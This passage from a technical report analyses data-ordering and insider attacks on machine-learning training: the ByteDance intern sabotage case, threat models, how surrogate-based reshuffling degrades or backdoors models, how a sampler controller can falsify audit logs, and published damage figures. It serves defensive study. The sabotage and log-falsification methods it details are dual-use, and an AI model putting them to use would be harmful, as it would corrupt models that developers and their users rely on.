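ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was dissatisfied with the allocation of resources, the motive also given in the rumours. It said that the tampering had affected a research project but no official ones. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, reported that the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing had accepted the suit. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) noted that a claim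 of this size against an intern is unusual in China. These reports date from late 2024 and do not include a judgment. The amount claimed is much smaller than the rumoured losses, but as a legal demand it does not measure the damage.

Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reported that a paper the former intern had co-authored won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published the paper with Peking University. A threat model that covers only outsiders or people who do little useful work would exclude someone in this position.

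ByteDance did not confirm which component the code attacked, so the case shows that an insider can sabotage training but is not a documented data-ordering attack. An industry source told Yicai that the case exposed a lack of "permission isolation", meaning limits on what each person can reach. Isolating teams from one another would probably not have been enough, since the intern belonged to the team whose training he disrupted. The limits would have to apply within the team, for example by letting researchers start their own jobs but not change code that other people's jobs use.

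### Three trust situations

The right defence depends on which principals the person checking the run can trust. ByteDance and the students in the study by Kim and colleagues were honest trainers with a hostile colleague or supplier. A client who pays someone else to do the training is in a different position, and an outsider who suspects the trainer is in a third.

An honest trainer wants a clean model and controls at least part of the pipeline. It can choose the seed and hide it from the storage operator, install an independent check, and stop the run if something looks wrong. Its main difficulty is that it may not know which component is hostile, so each check should rely on as few other components as possible.

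*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who outsources training by sending a dataset, an architecture and full training instructions to a cloud provider, which returns a model. The provider controls every component, including the logs, so it can add its own data and change the training method. Hashing the dataset doesn't help, because the client can't tell whether the provider trained on that dataset.

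The client knows what the provider was supposed to do. Jia and colleagues use this by having several providers run the same short stretches of training and comparing the resulting models. In a test where half the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6 per cent of the malicious ones. But the backdoors they list for their tests all rely on training examples that contain triggers, so the result may not hold for an attack that changes only the order of the data. They count data order among the ordinary sources of variation between honest providers, though they acknowledge in a footnote that reordering alone can in principle insert a backdoor.

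Their method also needs some of the providers to be honest, and it assumes that the malicious ones neither cooperate nor use identical backdoors. Even without a conspiracy, the comparison could fail if every provider installed the same compromised release of a framework, because the honest ones could then all return similarly damaged models that agree with each other. A client that outsources training therefore still has to consider the code provider.

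When the trainer is the suspect, the outside checker may be a regulator, a customer or a court. The trainer chose the data, its order and the code, and kept the records. Unlike the client in outsourced training, the checker never specified the run and has no independent account of what should have happened. A dishonest trainer could write a seed, a log and an explanation after training to fit the result. To prevent this, the trainer has to commit earlier, for example with a committed order (one fixed before training in a way that others can later recompute). The checker also needs saved checkpoints for replay (re-running part of training to see whether it gives the same result).

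| | Honest trainer, hostile component | Outsourced training | Trainer under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible attacker | Supplier, colleague or operator | The company that runs the training | The trainer |
| Who checks | The trainer | The client | An outsider |
| What the checker can rely on | The parts of the pipeline that the attacker doesn't control | Its own copy of the data and instructions | Only what the trainer fixed in advance or the outsider can recompute |
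| Suitable defence | Independent checks inside the pipeline | Comparing the work of several providers | Committed order and replay |

A defence that suits one situation can be useless or harmful in another. A secret seed helps an honest trainer because a hostile storage operator then can't predict the data order. If the trainer is the suspect, the same secrecy prevents an outsider from checking the order until the trainer reveals the seed.

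### Collusion and separation of duties

The attackers described so far act alone. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which one attack produces something that improves another. They study pairs in which both attackers target the finished model, and pairs in which one poisons the training and the other attacks afterwards. The second kind matters for backdoors because a storage operator who plants one still needs somebody to present the trigger to the finished model, which an ordinary client of the service could do.

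Attackers can gain a lot by cooperating. In one experiment, an attacker had to work out whether men appeared in 45 or 55 per cent of a model's training photographs, with women in the rest. The attacker was right 70 per cent of the time using models trained independently for comparison, and 98 or 99 per cent of the time using copies that a partner had extracted from the target model, depending on the copy's architecture.

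Duddu and colleagues don't cover two principals who both act during training, but their rule that collusion helps only if the partner supplies something the attacker lacks still applies. Someone who controls a sampler in the same process as the model already has both the order of the examples and their losses, and gains little from a partner. Someone who feeds a stream controls the order but can't see the model. A colleague who leaked the loss on each example would give that person most of what a whitebox attacker has. Together they could serve the examples in order of their true loss, which neither could do alone.

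Organisations usually guard against a single bad actor by separating duties, giving a task and the check on it to different people. Data pipelines often lack this separation even when they appear to have it. Suppose the sampler logs the index of every example it picks, and an auditor later compares this log with the order the seed should have produced. An attacker who controls the sampler can log the correct order and send the workers a different one. The audit passes every time because the attacker controls both the order and the log used to check it.

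Moving the log to another team helps only if it records the order in which training uses the examples. The storage team's logs show only which examples the loader requested, and the blackbox attack keeps those requests looking normal. The log has to record the order after the last component that could change it, as close to the gradient update as possible. That point is usually inside the training program, which the people who control the sampler also tend to have access to. A separate process could record the order there and send it to storage that those people can't edit.

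A simple test shows whether two duties are really separate. Write *A*(*c*) for the set of principals with authority over component *c*. A check *k* on that component protects against a principal in *A*(*c*) only if the principal is not also in *A*(*k*). Suppose the research team, the framework's maintainers and the cloud provider can all change the sampler, while the security team and the cloud provider can change the log:

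$$A(\text{sampler}) \cap A(\text{log}) = \{\text{cloud provider}\}$$

The log protects against the research team or the maintainers acting alone. Either would need help from the security team or the cloud provider to defeat it, but the cloud provider can defeat it without help. If a different company stored the log, any attack would need at least two principals.

That count is accurate only if the list of principals is. If one AI model wrote both the sampler and the logging code, the model belongs in both sets, even though two teams own the files. The list also depends on who is making it. A company worried about a rogue employee can count its research and security teams as separate principals, but a regulator who suspects the company has to count them as one, because the same managers can instruct both. To that regulator, a log kept by the security team is no more trustworthy than one kept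 by the researchers.

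## What the attacker must know: whitebox, blackbox and cases between

A principal's authority over a component determines what it can do to a training run, but not what it knows about the run. For example, a researcher who can log in to the training dashboard can watch the model's loss but may be unable to change a batch. The published blackbox attacks on data order combine very little knowledge with a great deal of control, so a threat model that ranks attackers by knowledge alone will underrate these attacks.

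### Little knowledge, full control

Shumailov and colleagues call their setting "one of the strongest threat models currently described in the literature", even though their blackbox attacker can't see the model and starts with no knowledge of the data. The phrase makes sense if it refers to how much the result proves, because an attack that works without this knowledge can be used by anyone with the same control, including people who know more. Security writers also use "strong" for an attacker with many powers, so a threat model is clearer without the word.

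One attacker is at least as strong as another only if it has at least as much knowledge, access and budget, so many pairs of attackers can't be ranked. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack, describes a blackbox attacker who does not know the victim's task, model or data and can only add poisoned examples during data collection, with no control over their order. The data-ordering attacker can only change the order of existing examples, so the success of either attack is no evidence about whether the other would succeed.

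Shumailov and colleagues compare their data-ordering attacks with four earlier attacks on six properties, such as whether the attacker needs to know the dataset or the model, and whether the attack changes or adds data. Their own attacks have none of the six, whereas *BadNets* requires knowledge of the dataset, and an attack that tampers with a model's starting weights requires knowledge of the model. But the data-ordering attacks can't work without control of the batching, a requirement that is easy to overlook because it is not among the six properties.

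Papers define these labels differently. Duddu and colleagues use "whitebox" only for an attacker who knows the architecture (the model's design), the parameters and the training configuration. Their "graybox" attacker knows the architecture and configuration but not the parameters. Their "blackbox" attacker knows none of these but can still send the model inputs and see its outputs, and "no access" describes an attacker who can't do even that. The blackbox attacker of Shumailov and colleagues would be "no access" under these definitions, since it never receives an output from the model under training. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, a whitebox attacker needs to know only the architecture and the distribution of the data, which would not be enough to compute the model's current loss.

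### The blackbox procedure

The attack of Shumailov and colleagues records the data during the first epoch and, from the second epoch on, reorders it by its loss on a surrogate model. It can sort individual examples or whole batches, for example from lowest loss to highest. The surrogate keeps training on the same data as the real model, and the attack uses it to re-rank all the recorded data for each epoch.

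"No prior knowledge of the data" therefore describes only the start of the run. By the end of the first epoch, the attacker has every example with its label, and only the model remains hidden. The surrogate helps make up for the lack of access to the model because it learns from the same batches in the same order. Once the attack begins, the bad ordering affects both models, which probably helps keep their losses similar.

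The attacker also needs to know enough about the task to build a surrogate that can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues chose a different surrogate for each dataset. Code hidden in a public toolkit would have to detect the data format and the number of classes, then select a surrogate automatically, so an attack on an unknown pipeline would be harder than the experiments suggest.

A whitebox attacker computes the real model's loss instead of using a surrogate, but still needs the examples. Scoring the whole dataset with the real model adds about a third to the computation of each epoch, far more than training and running a small surrogate. The attacker can avoid this extra computation by reusing the losses that training already computes, but those are out of date by the next epoch.

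### Why the attack sorts by loss

An attacker with unlimited computing power would search for the data order whose updates do the most harm. The part of an epoch's total update that depends on order combines the gradient of each batch with the curvature of the loss on every later batch. Maximising this directly takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues use the size of the loss, which is easier to compute, in place of the size of the gradient.

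For a classifier, a short calculation shows why this is reasonable. The usual loss is $L = -\log p$, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The model computes *p* from a score for each label. If *z* is the score of the correct label, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right| = 1 - p = 1 - e^{-L},$$

which rises with the loss. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and so is the derivative. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the derivative is 0.9. The gradient for the parameters begins with derivatives like this one and works back through the layers, so an example that the model already gets right hardly moves the parameters.

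The match is only approximate, because each layer multiplies the derivative by factors that differ between examples, and because the derivative barely changes at high losses, going only from 0.9 to 0.999 as the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may fail for some models and say they rely on it only to save computation.

Loss also doesn't show in which direction an example will push the parameters. Two examples with the same loss can push them in opposite directions, which doesn't matter to an attacker who only sorts examples by loss. An attacker planting a backdoor has to push the parameters in a particular direction, and so must compute gradients on the surrogate and hope they point the same way on the real model. This may be why hiding the model weakened the backdoor attack more than the reshuffling attack.

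### How good the surrogate has to be

The surrogates in the experiments were much simpler than their targets. For CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and the surrogate was LeNet-5, which has about 60,000. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small images in 100 classes, the target was ResNet-50 and the surrogate was MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones. For AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the target had three fully connected layers and the surrogate had one. None of the surrogates could match its target's accuracy.

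In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues found that blackbox reshuffling performed as well as whitebox reshuffling. A whitebox attacker uses the real model's losses, which is what a perfect surrogate would provide, so a better surrogate shouldn't improve the blackbox attack. This casts doubt on their inference that their results are a lower bound, meaning that an attacker with a better surrogate would do more damage.

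Better-informed and less-informed attackers may simply have tied because reshuffling drove the image classifiers close to random guessing, which left little room to do more damage. Reordering whole batches did less damage, so knowledge of the model might matter more there, and the reshuffling result does not rule that out.

Still, even a rough ranking should help the attacker a lot. Suppose the losses on the surrogate and the real model are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.5. If the attacker draws a batch of 512 from the 10% of examples with the highest surrogate losses, the batch's average loss on the real model will be about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. That is half of what perfect knowledge would achieve, but about 20 times the typical deviation of a random batch's average. With a correlation of 0.2, it would still be about eight times that deviation.

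The attacks can fail if the surrogate trains badly. After trying many settings, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that the attacks work well as long as the surrogate learns, does not converge immediately and has a high enough learning rate. This fits the procedure, which ranks examples by the surrogate's loss. If the surrogate has learned nothing, its losses don't indicate which examples are hard for the real model. If it fits every example almost immediately, its losses are all near zero and there is little difference to rank them by.

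For a defender, the practical consequence is that keeping the model secret offers little protection against reshuffling. It may be worth more against backdoors.

### Partial knowledge

Most real principals know more than the blackbox attacker and less than the whitebox one. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, treats knowledge of the training data, access to similar substitute data, feedback from the model during training and access to system metrics as separate requirements. The same approach works for data-ordering attacks, though the items differ a little:

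| What the attacker knows | What it adds | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | A surrogate of the same design | Anyone who can read the training code; everyone, if the team publishes the design |
| Dataset | No need for a recording epoch, and time to rank examples in advance | Data supplier or storage operator; everyone, if the dataset is public |
| Checkpoints | The real model's losses as of the last save | Storage operator, cloud provider, colleagues who can read the run's directory |
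| Loss curve | The average loss on each batch, and a sign of whether the attack is working | Colleagues, and any company that hosts the dashboard |
| Seed | The future data order, and often the starting weights | Anyone who can read the run's settings; every worker in a system like NoPFS |

Teams often write checkpoints to the same storage system that holds the data. A storage operator who looks like a blackbox attacker on a system diagram may then be able to read the whole model every few hours. To use a checkpoint, the operator also needs the architecture, which the saved files often reveal, and a machine that can run the model. If the training machine encrypts its checkpoints before saving them and keeps the key elsewhere, the operator is again a blackbox attacker.

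An attacker who sees the loss curve and knows which batch was used at each step can read off the real model's average loss on each batch. That is enough to reorder whole batches in a later epoch if their contents stay the same, but reshuffling examples between batches requires the loss on each example. With *N* examples in batches of *B*, each epoch yields *N*/*B* averages for *N* unknown losses, so the attacker would need at least *B* epochs to solve for them (128 epochs for batches of 128), and the losses would change in the meantime. Many dashboards also smooth the curve or record only some of the steps. The curve is more useful as feedback, since it lets the attacker weaken the attack if the damage becomes obvious.

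An attacker who cannot read the model directly may still be able to reconstruct it by combining several pieces of partial knowledge. Someone who knows the architecture, the seed and the exact software can often recompute the starting weights. With the data and the remaining settings as well, that person could repeat the training and obtain a close copy of the model at any step, using roughly as much compute as the original run. If a threat model lists "knows the seed" and "knows the architecture" as separate entries, each may therefore look harmless even when one principal has both.

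Li and colleagues tested an order-only attacker who uses starting weights in this way and also knows the model, the loss function and the data. The attacker builds a harmful opening sequence one example at a time. To test each candidate for the next position, the attacker restores the starting weights, trains on the sequence so far plus that candidate, and measures the sum of the weights in a chosen layer. The attacker keeps the candidate that gives the lowest sum, aiming to make some of the network's units output zero and stop learning.

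To choose 100 examples from a pool of 5,000, the search algorithm as written makes about 25 million single-example updates, more than 400 times the number of examples in the training set. An attacker who saved the weights after each choice could reduce this to about 500,000, which is manageable for the small digit classifier in the experiment but not for a large model. The chosen sequence also depends on the starting weights, and the paper does not establish how much the result would vary with others. A fresh secret seed might therefore be an easy defence against this attack, but it would not protect against a surrogate that learns as training proceeds.

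### Training in a single pass

Language-model pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, usually goes through most of that text only once, leaving the blackbox procedure no second epoch to attack. Neither Shumailov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested pretraining, so any conclusion about it is an inference from how the attacks work.

An attacker needs a recording epoch only if they first see the data as it passes, for example in a prefetch queue. A storage operator or data supplier usually has the text before training begins, but with index-based loading, neither can change the order while returning the examples the loader requests. The principals to worry about have the text in advance and can also set the order. Examples are a supplier who feeds a stream and an engineer who can read the corpus and write to the precomputed index file.

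An attacker without an advance copy of the data could read ahead of the training program into a buffer and sort its contents. This would need little storage. At 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch, ten batches contain about 42 million tokens, or less than 200 MB. But an attacker who must deliver every sequence exactly once can only rearrange them within the buffer, perhaps by serving each group of ten batches from lowest loss to highest. Each group would still be a fair sample of the text, so any lasting damage would have to come from the order inside it. A buffer holding a tenth of a trillion-token corpus would allow much more reordering and would need only 200 to 400 GB, but the attacker would have to read that far ahead without anyone noticing.

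Computing power is a greater difficulty. If the target has 70 billion parameters and the surrogate has a hundredth as many, training the surrogate on a trillion tokens of text and scoring that text would take about 5.6 × 10²¹ operations. This uses the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 160 days. The total is only 1.3 per cent of the computation in the main run, so a cloud provider could supply that much, but nobody could hide it in a storage controller.

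Every language model predicts the next token, so an attacker could use a small published model as the surrogate instead of training one, a shortcut that image classifiers usually don't offer. Scoring would then take about 40 GPU-days. However, a fully trained model would rank text by its general difficulty, which may differ from its difficulty for the target at a given point in training. Sorting might also have less effect than it does with photographs, because the loss on a long sequence averages thousands of predictions and probably varies less from one sequence to the next.

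The nearest experimental evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose attack takes place at the start of training and needs no recording epoch. The end of their first epoch is equivalent to the end of a single-pass run. At that point, the classifiers that started with 75 or 100 chosen examples were about one percentage point less accurate than the clean classifier, while the one that started with 20 was slightly more accurate. Each figure comes from one run on handwritten digits, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of danger to a large language model.

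After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a language model for several epochs on a much smaller dataset, so a blackbox attacker can record the data in the first epoch and attack in a later one. The surrogate also takes less compute to train on a smaller dataset. A threat model should therefore treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate runs, even if the same team uses the same loader for both.

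## Damage by order alone: reordering and reshuffling

When an attacker changes only the order of genuine training examples, the damage in published experiments ranges from nothing measurable to a model that never learns. The damage depends mainly on whether the attacker rearranges whole batches or regroups individual examples.

### Where the order enters the calculation

Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of two batches at the starting parameters $\theta_1$. The first step moves the parameters to $\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta g_1$. The second step uses the second batch's gradient at $\theta_2$, which has changed a little because the parameters have moved. For a small step it is about $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the curvature of the second batch's loss (its matrix of second derivatives). The two steps together give

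$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1.$$

If the batches swap places, the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$ and the rest stays the same. For a whole epoch of *N* batches, Shumailov and colleagues use the general form:

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The first sum stays the same if the attacker reorders the batches or regroups the examples into different batches of equal size. The double sum depends on the order because it multiplies each batch's gradient by the curvature of every batch that comes after it.

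A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let example A have the loss ½(θ − 1)² and example B the loss (3/2)(θ + 1)², and start at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients there are −1 for A and 3 for B, and the curvatures are 1 and 3. If A comes first, θ moves to 0.1, B's gradient is then 3.3, and θ ends at −0.23. If B comes first, θ moves to −0.3, A's gradient is then −1.3, and θ ends at −0.17. Without the order-dependent term, both orders would end at −0.2. The term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03 when A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = +0.03 when B does. The average loss is lowest at θ = −0.5, so starting with B makes less progress.

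The formula explains why order matters, but it can't predict the damage to a real network. Shumailov and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 model by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1. An epoch of 50,000 images in batches of 32 has about 1,563 updates, so η*N* is about 156, and the neglected terms are small only in directions where the curvature is well below 1/156.

The CIFAR-10 model used Adam, a variant of SGD that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. With Adam, the order affects even the first sum, because a batch moves the parameters further if it follows batches with small gradients. The learning rate was again 0.1, a hundred times PyTorch's default for Adam, and order effects grow with the learning rate.

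### Four ways to sort

The attacks use four orderings, all based on the surrogate's losses. Suppose eight items have losses from 1 to 8:

| Ordering | Sequence of losses |
|---|---|
| Low-high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| High-low | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 8, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 2, 8, 1 |

In batch reordering, the attacker changes the order of whole batches but not their contents. In batch reshuffling, the attacker sorts individual examples by loss and then cuts the list into batches, so each batch contains examples with similar losses. The oscillating orders then alternate between batches of hard examples and batches of easy ones.

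### Why averaging protects whole batches

Shumailov and colleagues derive a condition under which the high-low order is certain to increase the order-dependent term. The condition applies to a one-parameter model whose batch gradients are independent draws with positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. The curvature of each batch's loss lies between positive bounds *m* and *M*. Since the gradients are positive on average, training should lower the parameter, but the order-dependent term pushes it back up.

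In a random order, the average product of a batch's curvature and an earlier batch's gradient is at most μ*M*. If the attacker serves the largest gradients first, the earlier batch in any pair has the larger gradient of the two. For a normal distribution, the larger of two draws is on average σ/√π (about 0.56σ) above the mean. The average product is then at least *m*(μ + σ/√π). The attack is certain to increase the term if this is at least μ*M*, which gives

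$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right).$$

The paper's theorem covers other distributions by replacing 1/√π with a constant *K*, but the printed inequality, σ/μ ≥ *K*(*M*/*m* − 1), has *K* on the wrong side. The proof gives *K*σ/μ ≥ *M*/*m* − 1, which agrees with the formula above. For normally distributed gradients, the printed threshold is too low by a factor of π.

The gradient of a batch of *B* randomly chosen examples has the same mean as that of a single example, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √*B*, or about 5.7 for a batch of 32. If *M* is twice *m*, the condition requires σ/μ to be at least 1.8. The ratio for single examples would have to be about 10 to reach that with random batches of 32. Averaging also brings *M* and *m* closer together, which lowers the threshold, but the attacker's gain from sorting, *m*σ/√π, still shrinks with σ.

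Reshuffling avoids most of this loss. If the attacker fills a batch with 32 examples that have similar gradients, the average gradient is about as extreme as the individual ones.

The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. It also leaves out much of what happens in a deep network, where curvature can be negative and the attacker sorts by loss instead of by gradient.

Shumailov and colleagues found the same contrast between single examples and batches in a model with two parameters. They fitted a straight line to noisy points around *y* = 2*x* + 17, taking the points one at a time in order of error. The parameters kept swinging around the right values, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the swings much larger. When the attacker could only reorder batches of four points, the parameters converged.

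### Results on images and news articles

The main experiments ran for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, 200 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on AG News. Each figure in the table is the test accuracy, in per cent, at the epoch with the lowest test loss. The ranges cover the four orderings with batches of 32.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, recorded data | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
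| Reordering, data resampled every epoch | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, recorded data | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, data resampled every epoch | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

The 26 to 31 per cent accuracy for reshuffling on CIFAR-10 makes the attacked model look better than it was, because all four figures come from the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs the model did no better than guessing, which gives about 10 per cent accuracy with ten classes. A team that keeps its best checkpoint would therefore be left with a model trained for one epoch.

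Reordering can make an attacked run look better than a clean one to anyone who monitors only training accuracy. When the attacker reordered recorded CIFAR-10 batches, training accuracy rose from 95.5 per cent to more than 99 per cent, while test accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points.

### How much of the damage comes from order

In the main experiments, the attacker replays the batches it recorded in the first epoch. The image pipelines normally apply a new random crop and rotation to each photograph every epoch, but the replayed photographs keep their first ones, so the attack changes more than the order. The model sees less varied data and can memorise it more easily.

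Shumailov and colleagues also tested an attacker who resamples the data every epoch, with new batch contents, crops and rotations. Reordering then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points at every batch size they tried, and with batches of 128, two of the four orderings slightly improved it. Training accuracy also returned to its normal level. Most of the 12-point loss therefore probably came from repeating the same batches and crops. This would also explain why reordering recorded data had almost no effect on AG News, where normal training used no random cropping. A run that replayed the recorded data in random order would settle the question, but the results don't include one.

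This distinction matters when deciding what an attacker could do from each component. Attack code in a prefetch queue can replay photographs with their old crops and produce the larger effect. If the attack is in the sampler, the workers crop each photograph afresh, so the resampled results better indicate what reordering batches could do there.

Reshuffling remains destructive when the data are fresh. On CIFAR-10, every ordering left the model's accuracy at about 35 per cent or lower, whatever the batch size. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points with batches of 32 and by 57 to 62 points with batches of 128. A larger batch of similar examples leaves fewer opportunities for other examples to correct the model during the epoch.

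The image models may also be unusually vulnerable because ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch. A batch of similar images distorts these statistics as well as the gradient. Most large language models normalise each token's values separately, so they would not have this weakness.

On AG News with batches of 32, three of the orderings lowered accuracy to between 50 and 66 per cent, while oscillating inward lowered it by only about two points. Each accuracy comes from a single run, and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1 to 3 per cent for the image tasks and up to 15 per cent for the language task. The ranking of the orderings is therefore unreliable, especially on AG News, but the drop in the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy is far too large to be noise.

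### A single hostile epoch

An attacker may control the data order for only part of a training run. Shumailov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on randomly ordered data except in the tenth epoch, when the attacker chose the order. After low-high reordering of batches, accuracy was still 3 per cent lower at epoch 100. The most damaging order filled each batch with images of a single class, which undid much of the earlier learning.

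The 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is close to the normal variation between runs. It is also larger than the loss from low-high reordering with resampled data, even though that attack ran in nearly every epoch. The single-class result, which requires the attacker to regroup examples, is more convincing.

A still shorter attack had a small effect. Li and colleagues trained a digit classifier for five epochs, with an attacker who chose only the opening examples. When the attacker chose the first 100, accuracy was 1.6 points below the clean run after the second epoch and 0.9 points below after the fifth (95.0 against 95.9 per cent). The classifier kept learning throughout. By the end, choosing 50 examples had done less harm than choosing 20, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences.

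### What theory guarantees against any order

For some training problems, no order of the examples can prevent convergence. Das, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2022) proved this in *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* for an attacker who picks a new permutation in every epoch. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every example's loss function, the best possible parameters and all the parameters reached so far, which is more than any whitebox attacker has. The result covers minimax problems, in which some parameters minimise a function while others maximise it, and ordinary training is a special case.

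For ordinary training, the main theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each example's gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. The individual losses need not be convex.
- The average loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction.
- The learning rate is at most μ/(5*nl*²), where *n* is the number of examples (or of batches, if their contents are fixed) and *l* is the limit on how fast the gradients change. It also has to suit the length of the run.
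- Each example appears exactly once per epoch, which rules out batch replacement.

After *E* epochs, the squared distance from the best parameters is then at most of the order of

$$e^{-E/5\kappa^2} + \frac{1}{E^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ = *l*/μ is the condition number, which is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For random reshuffling, the second term is 1/(*nE*²). Once that term dominates, the guarantee under attack is weaker by a factor of *n*, and the attacked run needs about √*n* times as many epochs to reach the same guaranteed accuracy. For 50,000 examples, that is about 224 times as many. Das and colleagues also prove a similar result for some non-convex problems, as long as they satisfy a condition that rules out false minima and the gradients vary by a limited amount between examples.

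These guarantees are consistent with the experiments. With 50,000 examples, *l* = 1 and κ = 10, the theorem allows a learning rate of at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the 1/*E*² term takes over only after about 9,000 epochs. Real networks have larger condition numbers and violate the convexity assumption. The guarantee is useful for small convex models. If the learning rate is small enough, an attacker who controls only the order can delay the training of these models but cannot prevent it.

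A bad order can do more damage when training runs for fewer epochs than the condition number κ. *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (Kim, Cha and Yun, 2025) constructs problems on which training with the same fixed order in every epoch is very slow, even though every example's loss is strongly convex. If some of the individual losses are not convex, the remaining error can be far worse, with a lower bound that grows roughly as $e^{\kappa/2E}$ for large datasets, where E is the number of epochs. For κ = 1,000 and E = 50, that factor is about 22,000.

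These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't predict how a real network will behave. They do show that a guarantee for long runs doesn't automatically hold for short ones, and the paper counts large language model training as short. The paper also proves that repeating a well-chosen order can beat sampling with replacement, so a fixed order is not harmful in itself.

### How far order changes language models

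Recent experiments on data order in language models are mostly searches for an order that improves the model. None of them are attacks, but they give some idea of how much influence an attacker would have.

One random order is usually as good as another. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports tests on 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens, with five models per setting. When only the data order changed, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.007, roughly the same as when only the starting weights changed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different data orders and starting weights had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

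*PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of models in five sizes with ten seeds each, also shows largely stable training, with some exceptions. Learning failed in one run of a 410-million-parameter model. That run had its own starting weights and its own data order, so the data order may not have caused the failure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes runs that varied the two separately. Those runs suggest that data order may cause somewhat more variation than starting weights do.

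Stability across random orders is weak evidence of stability under chosen orders, because nearly every random order spreads easy and difficult text evenly through the run. Sorted text is a better test. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They kept the training samples the same and sorted them by word frequency, verb variety, or the age at which people typically learn the words.

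The effects were concentrated in a few skills. In models of up to 410 million parameters, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of *wh*-question by about 9 points on average. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases with superlative quantifiers, such as "at least", by about 14 points. An attacker could therefore damage one ability without changing the overall score much, at least in a small model. The differences in training stability had narrowed by 410 million parameters and were small at 1 billion.

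Sorting also changed when the model saw each source. For instance, the frequency order put more computer code near the beginning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the sources, but an attacker could exploit either.

Searching for an order can achieve more than sorting by a simple rule. In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted an expansion similar to the one above to Adam and used it to estimate the result of any order without retraining. They trained a 636-million-parameter model for one epoch on Wikipedia text divided into 256 batches. The best order they found lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.370 to 1.318. Values so close to 1 would normally mean almost perfect prediction, which is implausible for this model, so the comparison is more informative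 than the values.

An attacker could use the same search to find the order with the highest perplexity instead. The estimates are rough, however. The one for the best order was off by 0.028, more than half of the improvement. The method also computes the gradient of every batch at every saved point in training, so the computation it needs relative to an ordinary run grows with the number of batches. A run on a trillion tokens, with about four million tokens per batch, has some 238,000 batches, and the full calculation would take at least that many times the gradient computation of the run itself. The attacker would have to divide the data into far fewer, larger blocks.

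### The learning rate decides which positions matter

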